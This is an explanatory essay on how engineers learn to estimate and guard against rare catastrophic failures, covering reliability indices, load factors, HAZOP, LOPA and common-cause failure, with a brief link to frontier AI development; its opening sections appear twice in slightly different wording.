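# How engineers are taught to reason about rare catastrophic failure, and what AI developers could learn from it

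## Why rare catastrophes are hard to learn from, and how engineers are trained

Part of an engineer's education deals with accidents too rare to learn about on the job, such as the collapse of a stadium roof or an explosion at a chemical plant. Civil, chemical and safety engineers all receive some of this training, first at university and then at work, and it ranges from probability calculations to professional ethics. Most will retire without seeing the accident they trained to prevent. That is the aim, but it also makes the training hard to design, because teachers and students get little feedback on whether it worked.

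### Hazard, risk and tail

Engineers distinguish hazard from risk, two words that people mix up in ordinary speech. A hazard is a source of possible harm, whatever its likelihood, such as a reactive chemical or a heavy roof. Electropedia, an online technical vocabulary, gives the international standard definition as "potential source of harm" (*hazard*, 2013). Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and Electropedia's definition is nearly the same (*risk*, 2013). In *Nomenclature for Hazard and Risk Assessment in the Process Industries*, Jones (1992) gives the example of ten tonnes of a toxic material in bulk storage, which are a greater hazard than one tonne but pose no risk of injury if nobody is within reach of a leak.

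Jones reserves "risk" for likelihood alone, so that nobody can call the same plant high-risk in one sense and low-risk in another. The word now more commonly covers both likelihood and consequence. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* gives a simplified version in which risk is frequency multiplied by consequence. For example, one release a year, with one death per release, is a risk of one death a year.

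Multiplying probability by consequence hides the difference between frequent small accidents and rare large ones, though. One death every year and a thousand deaths once in a thousand years both average one death a year, but few people would treat them as the same problem. For accidents that can hit many people at once, engineers therefore usually draw a curve of how often accidents of each size occur. The far end of the curve shows the tail, the rare, extreme end of a probability distribution, where catastrophic events lie. River floods also have a tail. In most years the peak is near the middle of the distribution, and the flood that overtops the dam may be larger than any on record.

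### Why experience is a poor guide

If a chemical plant has one chance in 10,000 of a major explosion in any year, about 99.6% of engineers who work at such a plant for 40 years would never see one. If the plant were ten times more dangerous, 96% still wouldn't. A country with 10,000 plants of the safer kind would have about one explosion a year, so nearly all the information an engineer could learn from comes from other plants.

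According to the preface to the first edition of Jones's glossary (1985), the chemical industry came to this conclusion in the early 1970s, when companies were moving to larger and more intensive processes and "learning by mistakes" was "no longer tenable". Public attention followed in June 1974, after the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in England.

The safer an industry becomes, the fewer accidents it has to learn from. Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) describes commercial aviation as a victim of its own success in this respect, since "learning only from rare events means that learning only occurs rarely". One remedy in the note is to study a single event as a detailed story instead of counting it as one data point. This requires people to be willing to learn from the event. According to *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, an article on how organisations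 learn, people's existing beliefs do most to shape their reaction to a rare event, and those who think they have nothing to learn seldom learn anything.

People also seem to draw the wrong lesson from the experience they do have. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reviewed experiments in which people choose between gambles. In one, they choose between a sure loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. When people read the odds, most take the sure loss. When they have to learn the odds by clicking buttons and seeing the outcomes, most take the gamble, although it loses slightly more on average (3.2). They behave as if the rare loss counted for less than it should. Across many choices in which the rare event had a probability of 5% or less, the gap between the two conditions averaged 13.3 percentage points.

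These were small laboratory bets, and the events engineers worry about are often thousands of times rarer than 5%, so I don't expect the gap to be the same size in engineering.

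## Why rare catastrophes are hard to learn from, and how engineers are trained

Some accidents, such as the collapse of a stadium roof or an explosion at a chemical plant, are too rare for engineers to learn about from experience. Civil, chemical and safety engineers all receive some training for them, first at university and then at work, ranging from probability calculations to professional ethics. Most will retire without seeing the accident they trained to prevent. That is the aim, but it makes the training hard to design, because teachers and students get little feedback on whether it worked.

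### Hazard, risk and tail

Engineers distinguish between hazard and risk, which ordinary speech mixes up. A hazard is a source of possible harm, however likely the harm is, such as a reactive chemical or a heavy roof. The international standard wording is "potential source of harm", given in *hazard* (2013) in Electropedia, an online vocabulary of technical terms. Risk is the likelihood of a harm taken together with its severity, and Electropedia's *risk* (2013) has nearly the same definition. *Nomenclature for Hazard and Risk Assessment in the Process Industries* (Jones, 1992) gives the example of a toxic material in bulk storage. Ten tonnes of it are a greater hazard than one tonne, but if nobody is within reach of a leak there is no risk of injury.

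Jones uses "risk" to mean only likelihood, so that nobody can call the same plant high-risk in one sense and low-risk in another. The word now more commonly means likelihood and consequence combined. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* gives a simplified version in which risk is frequency multiplied by consequence. If there is one release a year and each release kills one person, the risk is one death a year.

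Multiplying frequency by deaths hides the size of each accident, though. One death every year and a thousand deaths once in a thousand years both average one death a year, but few people would treat them as the same problem. For accidents that can hit many people at once, engineers therefore usually draw a curve of how often accidents of each size occur. The far end of the curve covers the tail, the rare, extreme end of a probability distribution, where catastrophes lie. River floods also have a tail. Most years' peaks are near the middle of the distribution, but a flood that overtops a dam may be larger than any on record.

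### Why experience is a poor guide

Suppose a chemical plant has one chance in 10,000 of a major explosion in any year. About 249 out of 250 engineers who work at such a plant for 40 years would never see one. If the plant were ten times more dangerous, 96% of them would still never see one. A country with 10,000 plants at the original risk level would have about one explosion a year, so nearly all the information an engineer could get from these explosions would come from plants where that engineer never worked.

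The chemical industry came to this conclusion fairly recently. The preface to the first edition of Jones's glossary (1985) dates the change to the early 1970s, when companies were moving to larger and more intensive processes and "learning by mistakes" was "no longer tenable". Public attention followed in June 1974, after the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in England.

A good safety record leaves fewer accidents to learn from. Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) describes this problem in commercial aviation, where "learning only occurs rarely". One remedy in the note is to study a single event as a detailed story instead of counting it as one data point. People also have to be willing to learn from the event. According to *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, an article on how people and organisations learn, reactions to a rare event depend most on what people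 already believe, and those who think they have nothing to learn are unlikely to learn.

Evidence also suggests that people draw the wrong lesson from the experience they do have. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reviews experiments in which people choose between gambles. In one experiment, they choose between a sure loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. Most people take the sure loss when they read the odds, but most take the gamble when they have to learn the odds by clicking buttons and seeing the outcomes, even though the gamble loses slightly more on average (3.2). People who learn the odds this way behave as if the rare loss counted for less than it should. Across many such choices in which the rare event had a probability of 5% or less, the gap between the two conditions averaged 13.3 percentage points.

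These were small bets in a laboratory, and the events engineers worry about are often thousands of times rarer than 5%, so the size of the gap probably does not carry over. The gap plausibly runs in the same direction, though, because a career of uneventful shifts resembles a long run of clicks on which nothing bad came up. Engineers are trained mostly through description, which can cover events that nobody in the class will ever experience. But description can also bias judgment. Hertwig and Wulff cite work in which people who imagined an event afterwards rated it as more likely, so a course full of vivid disasters could leave students overestimating how likely some of them are.

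### The rule of three

In the simplest case, each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, so the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose we call a clean record surprising if its chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, a clean record becomes surprising once p exceeds about 3/n.

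Under the rule of three, after n independent trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who reported series of operations with no deaths. A surgeon with 100 such operations can rule out only death rates above about 3% at 95% confidence. If the true rate were 2%, there would still be about a 13% chance of no deaths in 100 operations.

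A stricter target, a failure rate below one in a million, requires more than three million trials without a failure, because 3/n must be below 1/1,000,000. At one trial a minute, day and night, that takes more than five and a half years. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester then needs about 4.7 million trials in total.

The bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions that matter. Three million crossings by ordinary cars are little evidence of how a bridge would fare in a hurricane. The bound is also a ceiling, and treating it as a best estimate can mislead. A part with 100 clean trials gets a bound of 3% and a part with 10,000 gets 0.03%, even if the two are equally good. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper on this situation, warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire in later decisions.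 It argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative" and recommends starting from whatever is already known about the event.

### When testing cannot reach the tail

For the most demanding systems, measuring reliability by testing would take impractically long. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission may be no more than one in a billion. A tester running one copy should expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait is still about 114 years.

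Fixing faults as tests reveal them does not solve this problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which one program's failure rate per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six versions. They estimated that about 17 bugs would have to be removed before the program reached one failure in a billion hours. Even with tests running a thousand times faster than real use, finding the last of those bugs would take 42 years.

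Redundancy makes a system much more reliable if its parts fail independently, but confirming independence by experiment would need the same impossible amount of testing. Suppose three separately written programs vote on every output, and each is wrong once in a million runs. If their errors are independent, two of them will be wrong together about three times in a trillion runs, which at one run per second is roughly a one-in-100-million chance of failure per hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the hourly chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100, so the assumption can change the estimate by a factor of up to a million. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, written 20 years after their own earlier paper on the problem, Littlewood and Strigini describe requirements that are often near the limit of what anyone can demonstrate, and sometimes beyond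 it.

Better statistics cannot remove the difficulty either. Mossel and Ohannessian (2019), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that no method can reliably learn the probability of unseen events, to within a given proportion, for every possible distribution. To see roughly why, suppose one machine fails once in a million runs and another once in 100 million. After 1,000 runs, almost certainly neither will have failed, so any method that uses only that record must give the same estimate for both, and the estimate will be far off for at least one. The theorem also shows that for any method there is some fixed distribution on which its proportional error never converges to zero, however much data it gets. The same holds for estimating the tail of a distribution.

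Mossel and Ohannessian show that learning becomes possible again under suitable assumptions about the shape of the distribution. Engineers routinely make such assumptions, using what they know from outside the record, such as how steel yields, how a valve sticks, or what happened at another company's plant. Their estimates are only as good as those assumptions, and much of an engineer's training consists of learning how to make them and when to distrust them.

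### From degree to practice

Formation is an engineer's whole professional preparation: the degree, supervised practice, any licence, and the duties they accept. The US National Science Foundation's *Professional Formation of Engineers (PFE)* programme also counts informal learning and "value systems". That seems right for this subject, since an attitude to danger is hard to learn from a textbook.

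In the United States, engineers usually start with a four-year degree from an accredited programme, meaning one that an outside body has approved against published criteria. They then practise under experienced engineers. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Commentary on the ABET Program Criteria for Civil and Similarly Named Programs* (2024) stresses that preparation has to include both formal education and mentored experience. Some engineers go on to get a licence, which legally permits them to take responsibility for engineering work offered to the public. The National Society of Professional Engineers lists two examinations and four years of experience under a licensed engineer among the requirements. A licence or membership of a professional society normally comes with a code of ethics. Employers add their own training in procedures and emergencies throughout an engineer's time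 with them.

The three branches differ in what fails, how much data they have, and who is responsible for a failure. In civil engineering, a structure fails. Engineers have plenty of measurements of loads and material strengths but few collapses to study, and a named, licensed engineer often seals the plans. In chemical engineering, the failure is typically a release from a plant. Valves and pumps break often enough for engineers to estimate failure rates, but major releases are rare, and the operating company is mainly responsible. Safety engineers work across industries on whole systems of equipment, software and people. They have good data on hardware that wears out but poor data on software and new designs, and employers, suppliers and regulators share responsibility.

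Examination figures reflect the difference in who is held accountable. In 2022–23, 378 people sat the chemical engineering version of the final US licensing examination for the first time, compared with about 12,400 for the civil versions, according to *Squared 2023* (2024) from NCEES, the council that runs the examinations. *A Primer on Engineering Licensure in the United States* explains that some states exempt manufacturers and certain utilities from the licence requirement, which is one reason for the gap.

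In all three branches, training for rare catastrophes aims to teach engineers six things. They should be able to estimate how likely a failure is when nobody has seen one, find the hazards in a design before anything goes wrong, and learn from other people's accidents. They should also be able to decide well under pressure, for instance when an alarm sounds or a deadline is close. Finally, they should accept a duty to the public and stay current as methods and technologies change.

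University rules cover this list unevenly. ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs, 2025*, which most US engineering degrees follow, lists seven general outcomes for graduates, including public safety, ethical responsibility and the ability to acquire new knowledge. It does not list hazard identification, the study of past accidents or practice under pressure among them, so teaching these depends on the rules for each branch, individual teachers and employers.

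Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the systems built on them, now face the same problem. The accidents that worry them most have not happened, and each new model is a different system, so the count of trials without an accident largely starts again with every release. New graduates do not need a licence to work on these models, so developers decide what their engineers should learn about rare catastrophic failures.

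## Calculating the chance that a structure fails

Civil engineering students learn to calculate the chance that a structure such as a stadium roof will collapse, because nobody can build it a million times and count the failures. They start from two quantities that engineers can measure, the load on the structure and its strength, and work out how likely the load is to exceed the strength.

Loads include the structure's own weight (the dead load), people and furniture (the live load), wind, snow and earthquakes. Strength, or resistance, is the largest load a part can carry. A limit state is the point at which a structure stops doing its job. The National Bureau of Standards' *NBS Special Publication 577* (1980), the study behind modern American load rules, separates ultimate limit states, such as a beam breaking or a building overturning, from serviceability limit states, such as a floor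 that sags or shakes too much. Engineers accept a higher chance of serviceability failures because these rarely kill anyone.

### The reliability index

A beam's strength R might average 100, with a standard deviation of 10 because steel and dimensions vary. The heaviest load Q in the beam's lifetime might average 60, with a standard deviation of 8. The beam fails if the margin, R − Q, falls below zero.

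The average margin is 40. To find how much the margin varies, students add the variances (the squared standard deviations), which is correct if load and strength vary independently. The variances add even though the margin is a difference, because a heavy load uses up margin just as weak steel does. Here 10² + 8² = 164, so the margin's standard deviation is √164, or about 12.8. The reliability index, β, is the average margin counted in standard deviations:

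β = (mean R − mean Q) / √(σR² + σQ²) = 40 / 12.8 ≈ 3.1

If load and strength both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), so does the margin. A normal variable falls more than 3.1 standard deviations below its mean with a probability of about 0.0009, so roughly one such beam in 1,100 would fail.

If the load is harder to predict, with a standard deviation of 12 instead of 8, the margin's standard deviation rises to 15.6 and the index drops to about 2.6. The failure probability rises nearly sixfold, to 0.0052.

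The older method did not show this difference. Engineers divided strength by load to get a factor of safety, which is 100/60, or 5/3, for both beams. American codes worked roughly this way until the 1960s. NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a history of the change, also uses 5/3 as its example, and says that "no one knew what the risk of failure was" for a structure designed to that factor.

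### How the assumed distribution changes the tail

The figure of 0.0009 depends on the bell curve being accurate far from the average, where engineers have hardly any data. Suppose the strength is exactly 100 and only the load varies, with a yearly maximum that has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 8. If the yearly maximum follows a bell curve, it exceeds 100 with a probability of about 3 in 10 million. Engineers often describe yearly maxima with the Gumbel distribution instead, which has a longer upper tail. With the same mean and standard deviation, it gives a probability of about 9 in 10,000, roughly 3,000 times higher.

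| Yearly maximum load exceeds | Normal | Gumbel |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 9 |
| 80 | 1 in 160 | 1 in 44 |
| 90 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 220 |
| 100 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 1,100 |

Fifty years of records would not be enough to tell which curve is right. The chance of seeing no load above 80 in that time is 73% under the normal curve and 32% under the Gumbel, so a record without one would favour the normal curve by only about two to one. The National Bureau of Standards used the Gumbel curve for wind because studies of extreme wind data supported it. Mathematics also narrows the choice, because the largest of many independent values tends to follow one of a small family of curves that includes the Gumbel.

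The result also depends on the method of calculation. In one example, the National Bureau of Standards applied the simple formula in two ways to a steel beam under a fixed bending load. Comparing the beam's strength with the load gave an index of 3.97, and comparing the steel's yield stress with the stress in the beam gave 4.28. The two comparisons are mechanically equivalent, but the implied failure probabilities differ by a factor of about four. A better method avoids this problem by measuring the shortest distance, in standard deviations, from the average values to the boundary where the beam fails. Combined with a more realistic distribution for the steel, it gave an index of 5.14.

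For these reasons the 1980 study calls its probabilities "notional", meaning that engineers should use them to compare designs, not to predict how many structures will collapse. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), which publishes a model code for such calculations, similarly treats the probabilities as degrees of belief.

### Return periods

Designers usually see wind, snow and flood loads expressed as return periods. A T-year event has a probability of 1/T of being equalled or exceeded in any one year, so a 100-year flood has a 1% chance each year. If years are independent, the chance of at least one such flood in 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, and the chance is still 1% in the year after a 100-year flood.

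In the 1980 study, the design wind or snow load for an ordinary building was the 50-year value, which has a 64% chance of occurring during a 50-year life. A load of that size should not bring the building down, because engineers add further safety factors. The current American standard includes more of the safety margin in the design wind speed itself. The International Code Council's *Demystifying Loads for Building Officials* (2024) lists 700-year winds for ordinary buildings, which have about a 7% chance of occurring in 50 years, and 1,700-year winds for a higher risk category, which have about a 3% chance.

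Engineers estimate return periods, often from short records, and the estimates change. *Development of Safety in Structural Standards* (Proske, 2023) describes a proposal, made after floods in 2002, 2006, 2011 and 2013, to raise the Elbe's design flood from 4,000 to 4,545 cubic metres per second.

### From target reliability to load factors

Few practising engineers calculate a reliability index. Code committees do it for them and publish the result as multipliers for strength and load. The beam with an index of 3.1 is most likely to fail with its strength and load both at 75.6. A committee could therefore tell designers to multiply the average strength by 0.756 and the average load by 1.26, and to check that the reduced strength is at least as large as the increased load. A designer who just meets that rule for a similar beam gets an index of about 3.1 without calculating it.

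Actual codes use the same form, which engineers call load and resistance factor design:

φRₙ ≥ γ₁Q₁ + γ₂Q₂ + …

Rₙ is the nominal strength, calculated with the code's formula, and each Q is the effect of a nominal load taken from the code. The resistance factor φ is normally below 1, and the load factors γ are mostly above 1, with larger values for loads that vary more. The 1980 study recommended 1.2D + 1.6L for dead load D and live load L. If D is 20 and L is 30, the factored load is 24 + 48 = 72. With a resistance factor of 0.9, typical for a steel beam in bending, the beam needs a nominal strength of at least 80.

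To set targets, the National Bureau of Standards calculated the index implied by the codes of the 1970s for many beams, columns, walls and connections. The results ranged from 1.5 for some metal parts in tension to over 7 for certain masonry walls. The Bureau took typical values as its targets, so new buildings would be roughly as safe as those engineers were already building. The targets were 3.0 for dead load with live load or snow, 2.5 when wind was added, and 1.75 for earthquakes. If these are read as real probabilities of failure over 50 years, they are about 0.1%, 0.6% and 4%. The Bureau did not try to justify the lower targets for wind and earthquakes. It kept them because buildings seemed to perform well enough, and left the question to a "profession-wide debate".

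One gain is speed, since the designer multiplies, adds and compares, and "is never required to consider probabilities per se", as the National Bureau of Standards notes. Another is consistency, since the same load factors apply to steel, concrete and timber.

Separate factors also catch dangers that a single safety factor misses. In an example from the 1980 study, a structure's weight squeezes one side with a stress of 400 pounds per square inch while the design wind pulls on it with 500. The net pull is 100, half of the material's tensile strength of 200, which gives a single safety factor of two. If the wind effect is 20% greater, the wind's pull rises to 600 and the net pull to 200, the material's limit. Engineers have blamed this mechanism for the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England. The study's rule for opposing loads is to multiply the weight by 0.9 and the wind by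 1.3. The net pull is then 650 − 360 = 290, which exceeds the material's strength, so the designer would reject the structure.

### When the factors stop applying

A student can learn this arithmetic without learning where the numbers came from, and then can't tell when they don't apply. The National Bureau of Standards warned that its factors were for buildings and similar structures, not for bridge traffic or reactor containments. Köhler's lecture notes, *Calibration* (2020), describe design standards as simple rules that are generally meant for regular structures and address reliability only implicitly.

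The factors can be wrong even for ordinary buildings, as they were for snow. For about 40 years, American designers multiplied the 50-year snow load by 1.6. STRUCTURE magazine's *What Has Changed and Why?* explains that the 1.6 came from the average behaviour of snow at eight locations. In Minneapolis, snow stays on the ground every winter, so extreme winters are not much worse than normal ones, and 1.6 was larger than necessary. In Baltimore, snow usually melts between storms, but it could pile up if a series of heavy storms came in an unusually cold winter, so 1.6 was too small.

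ASCE 7-22, the 2022 edition of the national load standard, replaced the single factor with loads calculated site by site to give every place the same reliability index of 3.0. Baltimore's factored ground load rose from 40 pounds per square foot (25 × 1.6) to 60. In the magazine's test of a metal building, the change added about 1% to the cost. A designer in Baltimore could have applied the old factor correctly for a whole career without seeing the problem, but local officials in Baltimore County, Denver and Portland had seen it and already set higher loads.

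An index of 3.0 corresponds here to a failure probability of about 3 in 100,000 a year. Snow records cover well under 150 years, and many cover less than 50, so the new loads still depend on extending a fitted curve far past the data. The new loads use much more data, from nearly 8,000 measurement sites, and the curve can take a different shape at each site, but someone still had to choose the family of curves.

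European codes are uneven in the same way. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* calculated the index for a wide range of design situations under the Eurocodes, the shared European standards. The average was generally above the target, but the values varied widely and a non-negligible share of designs fell short.

### Human error

The probabilities above cover variation in loads, materials, dimensions and formulas, but not what engineers call gross errors, such as an engineer forgetting a load or a contractor leaving out reinforcement. *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* (Ren, Terwel and van Gelder, 2023), a review of 216 publications, reports that many studies attribute 60–90% of structural failures to human error. The reviewers are wary of what that figure means because many investigations stop once they find somebody's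 mistake, without examining the deadline, budget or poor communication behind it.

Adding strength protects poorly against gross errors. Suppose one beam in 1,000 has an undetected error that halves its strength, and the rest are like the beam with an index of 3.1. Beams with the error fail about 86% of the time, which raises the overall failure probability from 0.0009 to about 0.0017. Strengthening the design until the calculated index is 4 reduces the calculated probability about 28-fold, to 0.00003, but reduces the overall probability only about 2.5-fold, to 0.0007, because beams with the error still usually fail. If checkers also catch nine errors in ten, the overall probability drops to about 0.0001.

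Engineers therefore leave gross errors mostly to checking. JCSS's *Target Reliability* pairs its formal failure probability requirements with assumptions about quality assurance, such as supervision of design and construction to prevent gross errors. If nobody does this checking, a target index of 3.0 is a poor guide to the actual chance of failure.

Omissions are the hardest errors to include in the calculation, and Ren and colleagues describe them as the most common kind. Researchers have tried to model human error by shifting or widening the distributions of load and strength. That does not work if the engineer never thought of a load or a way the structure could fail, because there is no distribution to adjust. The reviewers recommend detailed procedures, checklists and review by experienced engineers, ideally before construction starts.

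### Calculated and observed failure rates

If the calculations leave out a major cause of failure, real structures should fail more often than calculated. Several researchers cited by Ren and colleagues report that they do. According to course slides from Gdańsk University of Technology, computed failure probabilities for buildings and bridges lie between one in a million and one in 100 million, but observed rates may be ten times higher because of human error.

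Proske found the opposite. He compared the median of published failure calculations with the median observed collapse frequency for several types of structure. Per million structures per year, his figures are:

| Structure | Calculated failures | Observed collapses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 200 | 117 | 1.7 |
| Dams | 346 | 302 | 1.15 |
| Tunnels | 530 | 215 | 2.5 |
| Retaining walls | 1,350 | 814 | 1.7 |
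| Buildings | 10.6 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Nuclear power plants | 20.4 | 23.1 | 0.88 |

I would not put much weight on how well the two columns agree, because they measure different things. Proske and Schmid (2022) explain in *Comparison of the Collapse Frequency and Failure Probability of Buildings* that a calculated failure means the load exceeds the strength at one place in one part, which may not bring the building down. Counting such failures makes the calculated rate too high as an estimate of collapses, but leaving out human error makes it too low, so the two faults may partly cancel.

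The estimates behind the medians also vary hugely. The 21 building studies that Proske and Schmid used gave probabilities from 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻¹ a year. The bottom of that range cannot describe a real building, since the chance that somebody made a serious mistake is far larger. Three of the studies dealt with human failure, which building codes generally exclude. The observed figure for buildings also leaves out earthquakes and floods, and including them could put the ratio anywhere from just below 1 to well over 20.

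The researchers also disagree about causes. Proske attributes the vast majority of collapses to large natural events, mainly rivers undermining or sweeping away bridges and earthquakes destroying buildings, and gives poor design a minor role in industrialised countries today. Part of the disagreement may come from how collapses are classified, since an investigator could attribute the collapse of a bridge with shallow foundations in a fast river to either cause. Both sides can agree that the calculations are useful for comparing similar designs. The evidence for reading them as collapse rates is much weaker, especially for new or unusual structures with no record to compare against.

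### What a dedicated course contains

Many civil engineering students could graduate having studied probability in a statistics class and load factors in a design class, with little to connect the two. American accreditation rules require both probability and principles of risk, but ASCE notes that neither needs a separate course.

According to its description, Columbia University's course *Uncertainty and Risk in Civil Infrastructure Systems* starts with set theory, Bayes' theorem (the rule for updating a probability on new evidence) and the normal, lognormal and Poisson distributions. Students then model failures, assess risks and practise explaining the results to decision-makers. The case studies come from infrastructure, environmental, mechanical and aerospace engineering, and from construction management.

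Courses in structural reliability go further into how codes work. The notes for *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering (2001)*, a short course held in Malta, cover how to model loads, materials and dimensions, and then how to calibrate partial coefficients, the European counterpart of load and resistance factors. *Reliability background of the Eurocodes*, by Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues, is a European Commission reference that would suit such a course. It adds deterioration, inspection and the assessment of existing structures, where engineers can update their estimates from what they observe.

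Columbia's description does not mention human error, but the Malta notes have a chapter on gross errors and quality assurance, right after the one on calibrating the factors.

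## Finding hazards and estimating accident frequency in chemical and safety engineering

A structural engineer who calculates the reliability of a beam already knows how the beam could fail. A chemical plant has thousands of valves, pumps and instruments, and often contains substances that can react with each other, so engineers first have to work out what could go wrong. Chemical and safety engineering students therefore learn to look for hazards before they estimate accident frequencies, and they start by asking whether a hazard needs to be there.

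### Removing the hazard

Inherently safer design means removing or reducing a hazard instead of adding equipment to control it, because equipment such as a relief valve can fail. Engineers can keep less of a dangerous chemical on site, replace it with a safer one, run the process at a lower temperature or pressure, or simplify the plant so that there are fewer ways to operate it wrongly.

*Improve Process Safety in Undergraduate Education* (Gyenes, 2019) describes learning outcomes that the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre wrote for undergraduates after asking companies what they expected. The outcomes put inherent safety before barriers such as alarms and relief valves, and risk assessment last.

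*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes an ammonia store whose designers had made some of these choices. Its main tank holds up to 15,000 tonnes at −33 °C and atmospheric pressure. If it leaks, the ammonia forms a pool that evaporates gradually. Ten smaller tanks each hold up to 100 tonnes under pressure at ordinary temperatures, and ammonia escaping from one would partly turn to gas at once.

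Reducing one hazard can increase another. A smaller main tank would need more deliveries by ship, and the loading arm, the jointed pipe between ship and shore, could break or come loose during any of them. Assuming eight ship visits a year, five teams of risk analysts each estimated that the loading arm at this store would fail at least 25 times as often as the main tank would rupture. To decide how much ammonia to store, an engineer needs to know how each accident could happen, how bad it would be and roughly how often to expect it.

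### HAZOP

In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team goes through the drawings of a plant one section at a time and asks what would happen if conditions departed from the design. The team usually includes an experienced leader, a process engineer, an instrument engineer and someone who operates the plant. They first agree what a section should do, such as carry two tonnes of chemical A an hour from a storage tank to a reactor. Then they combine guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with flow, pressure and temperature to describe deviations, such as "no flow". For each deviation they look for causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and they record an action if the safeguards seem too weak.

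Suppose that A reacts with chemical B in the reactor and gives off heat, which cooling water carries away. Part of the team's record might look like this:

| Deviation | Possible cause | Possible consequence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flow of A | The pump stops | The reactor cools; when the pump restarts, A builds up unreacted and then reacts all at once | Block the feed automatically when the reactor is too cold |
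| Reverse flow | The pump stops while the reactor is under pressure | B runs back into the storage tank and reacts with tonnes of A, with no cooling | Add an automatic shut-off valve, since non-return valves can leak |
| High temperature | Cooling water fails | The reaction speeds up and gives off still more heat until the vessel bursts | Stop the feed automatically; check the size of the relief valve |

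On the drawing, an arrow points from the tank to the reactor, and a designer thinking about how the plant should work has little reason to imagine flow in the opposite direction. The guide words lead the team to consider reverse flow, but the team will record it as harmless if nobody in the room knows that B reacts with A in the tank.

HAZOP is a settled method with an international standard, IEC 61882. According to Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017), good practice in the process industries was already consistent with the standard's 2016 revision.

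### LOPA

After a HAZOP team finds that high temperature might burst a reactor, it still has to decide how many safeguards are enough. Layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, is a quick way to do this. The analyst takes one scenario, estimates how often its trigger occurs, and multiplies that frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails.

Suppose that the loop controlling the reactor's temperature fails once in 10 years. An alarm should then prompt the operator to act, but this fails 1 time in 10. A relief valve should release the pressure, but it fails 1 time in 100. The frequency of a burst reactor is

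0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year, or once in 10,000 years.

If the company's target for an accident this severe is once in 100,000 years, the plant needs one more safeguard that fails no more than 1 time in 10. An automatic shutdown of the feed could be that safeguard.

The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards are independent of the trigger and of each other. Suppose the alarm and the control loop share a sensor. If the sensor sticks at a normal temperature, the loop lets the reactor overheat and the alarm doesn't sound. The analyst then gives the alarm no credit, and the estimate becomes 0.1 × 0.01, or once in 1,000 years. The plant now misses its target by a factor of 100, so adding one safeguard that cuts the frequency tenfold is no longer enough. The automatic shutdown also needs its own sensor, or the analyst can't credit it either.

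Leaving the alarm out of the calculation is deliberately cautious. If the sensor caused only three in ten of the loop's failures, the alarm would still work after most of the others, and the estimated accident frequency would be about once in 2,700 years. But analysts rarely know the sensor's share of the failures, and the cautious rule is quick to apply. Finding the shared sensor is harder than the arithmetic, because someone has to trace the wiring or read the instrument drawings.

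### Fault trees and common causes

LOPA follows one path from a trigger to an accident. When failures can combine in many ways, engineers draw a fault tree, which works back from the accident to the combinations of component failures that would produce it. Engineers have used fault trees since the Minuteman missile and Boeing 747 projects of the 1960s, according to *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014).

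The tree joins events with AND and OR gates. If a reactor loses cooling only when pump 1 and pump 2 both fail, the analyst multiplies the two probabilities. If a jammed shared valve would also stop the cooling, the analyst adds the probability of a jam, which is accurate enough when the probabilities are small. The analyst then lists the smallest sets of failures that are enough to cause the accident. A set with only one failure, such as the jammed valve, deserves attention first.

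If each pump fails 1 time in 100 and the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. But the pumps may share a blocked water intake, a bad batch of oil or a technician who fits the same part wrongly twice. Engineers call such a shared event a common-cause failure. Suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from causes that strike both. The chance of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and each pump also fails on its own with a probability of 0.009. The chance of losing both is

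0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108, or about 1 in 900.

Assuming that a tenth of the failures have shared causes makes the estimated chance of losing cooling 11 times higher. A third identical pump would hardly help if the shared causes disable all three, because the chance would still be about 1 in 1,000. If all failures were independent, it would be one in a million. A pump of a different make, with its own power supply and a different maintenance crew, would help much more.

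The weak point is the assumption that shared causes account for one tenth of failures. If they accounted for only one in 50, the chance of losing both pumps would be about 1 in 3,400. Double failures are rare, so engineers often have to estimate the share from other plants or from judgment. Butler and Finelli found the same difficulty with software.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

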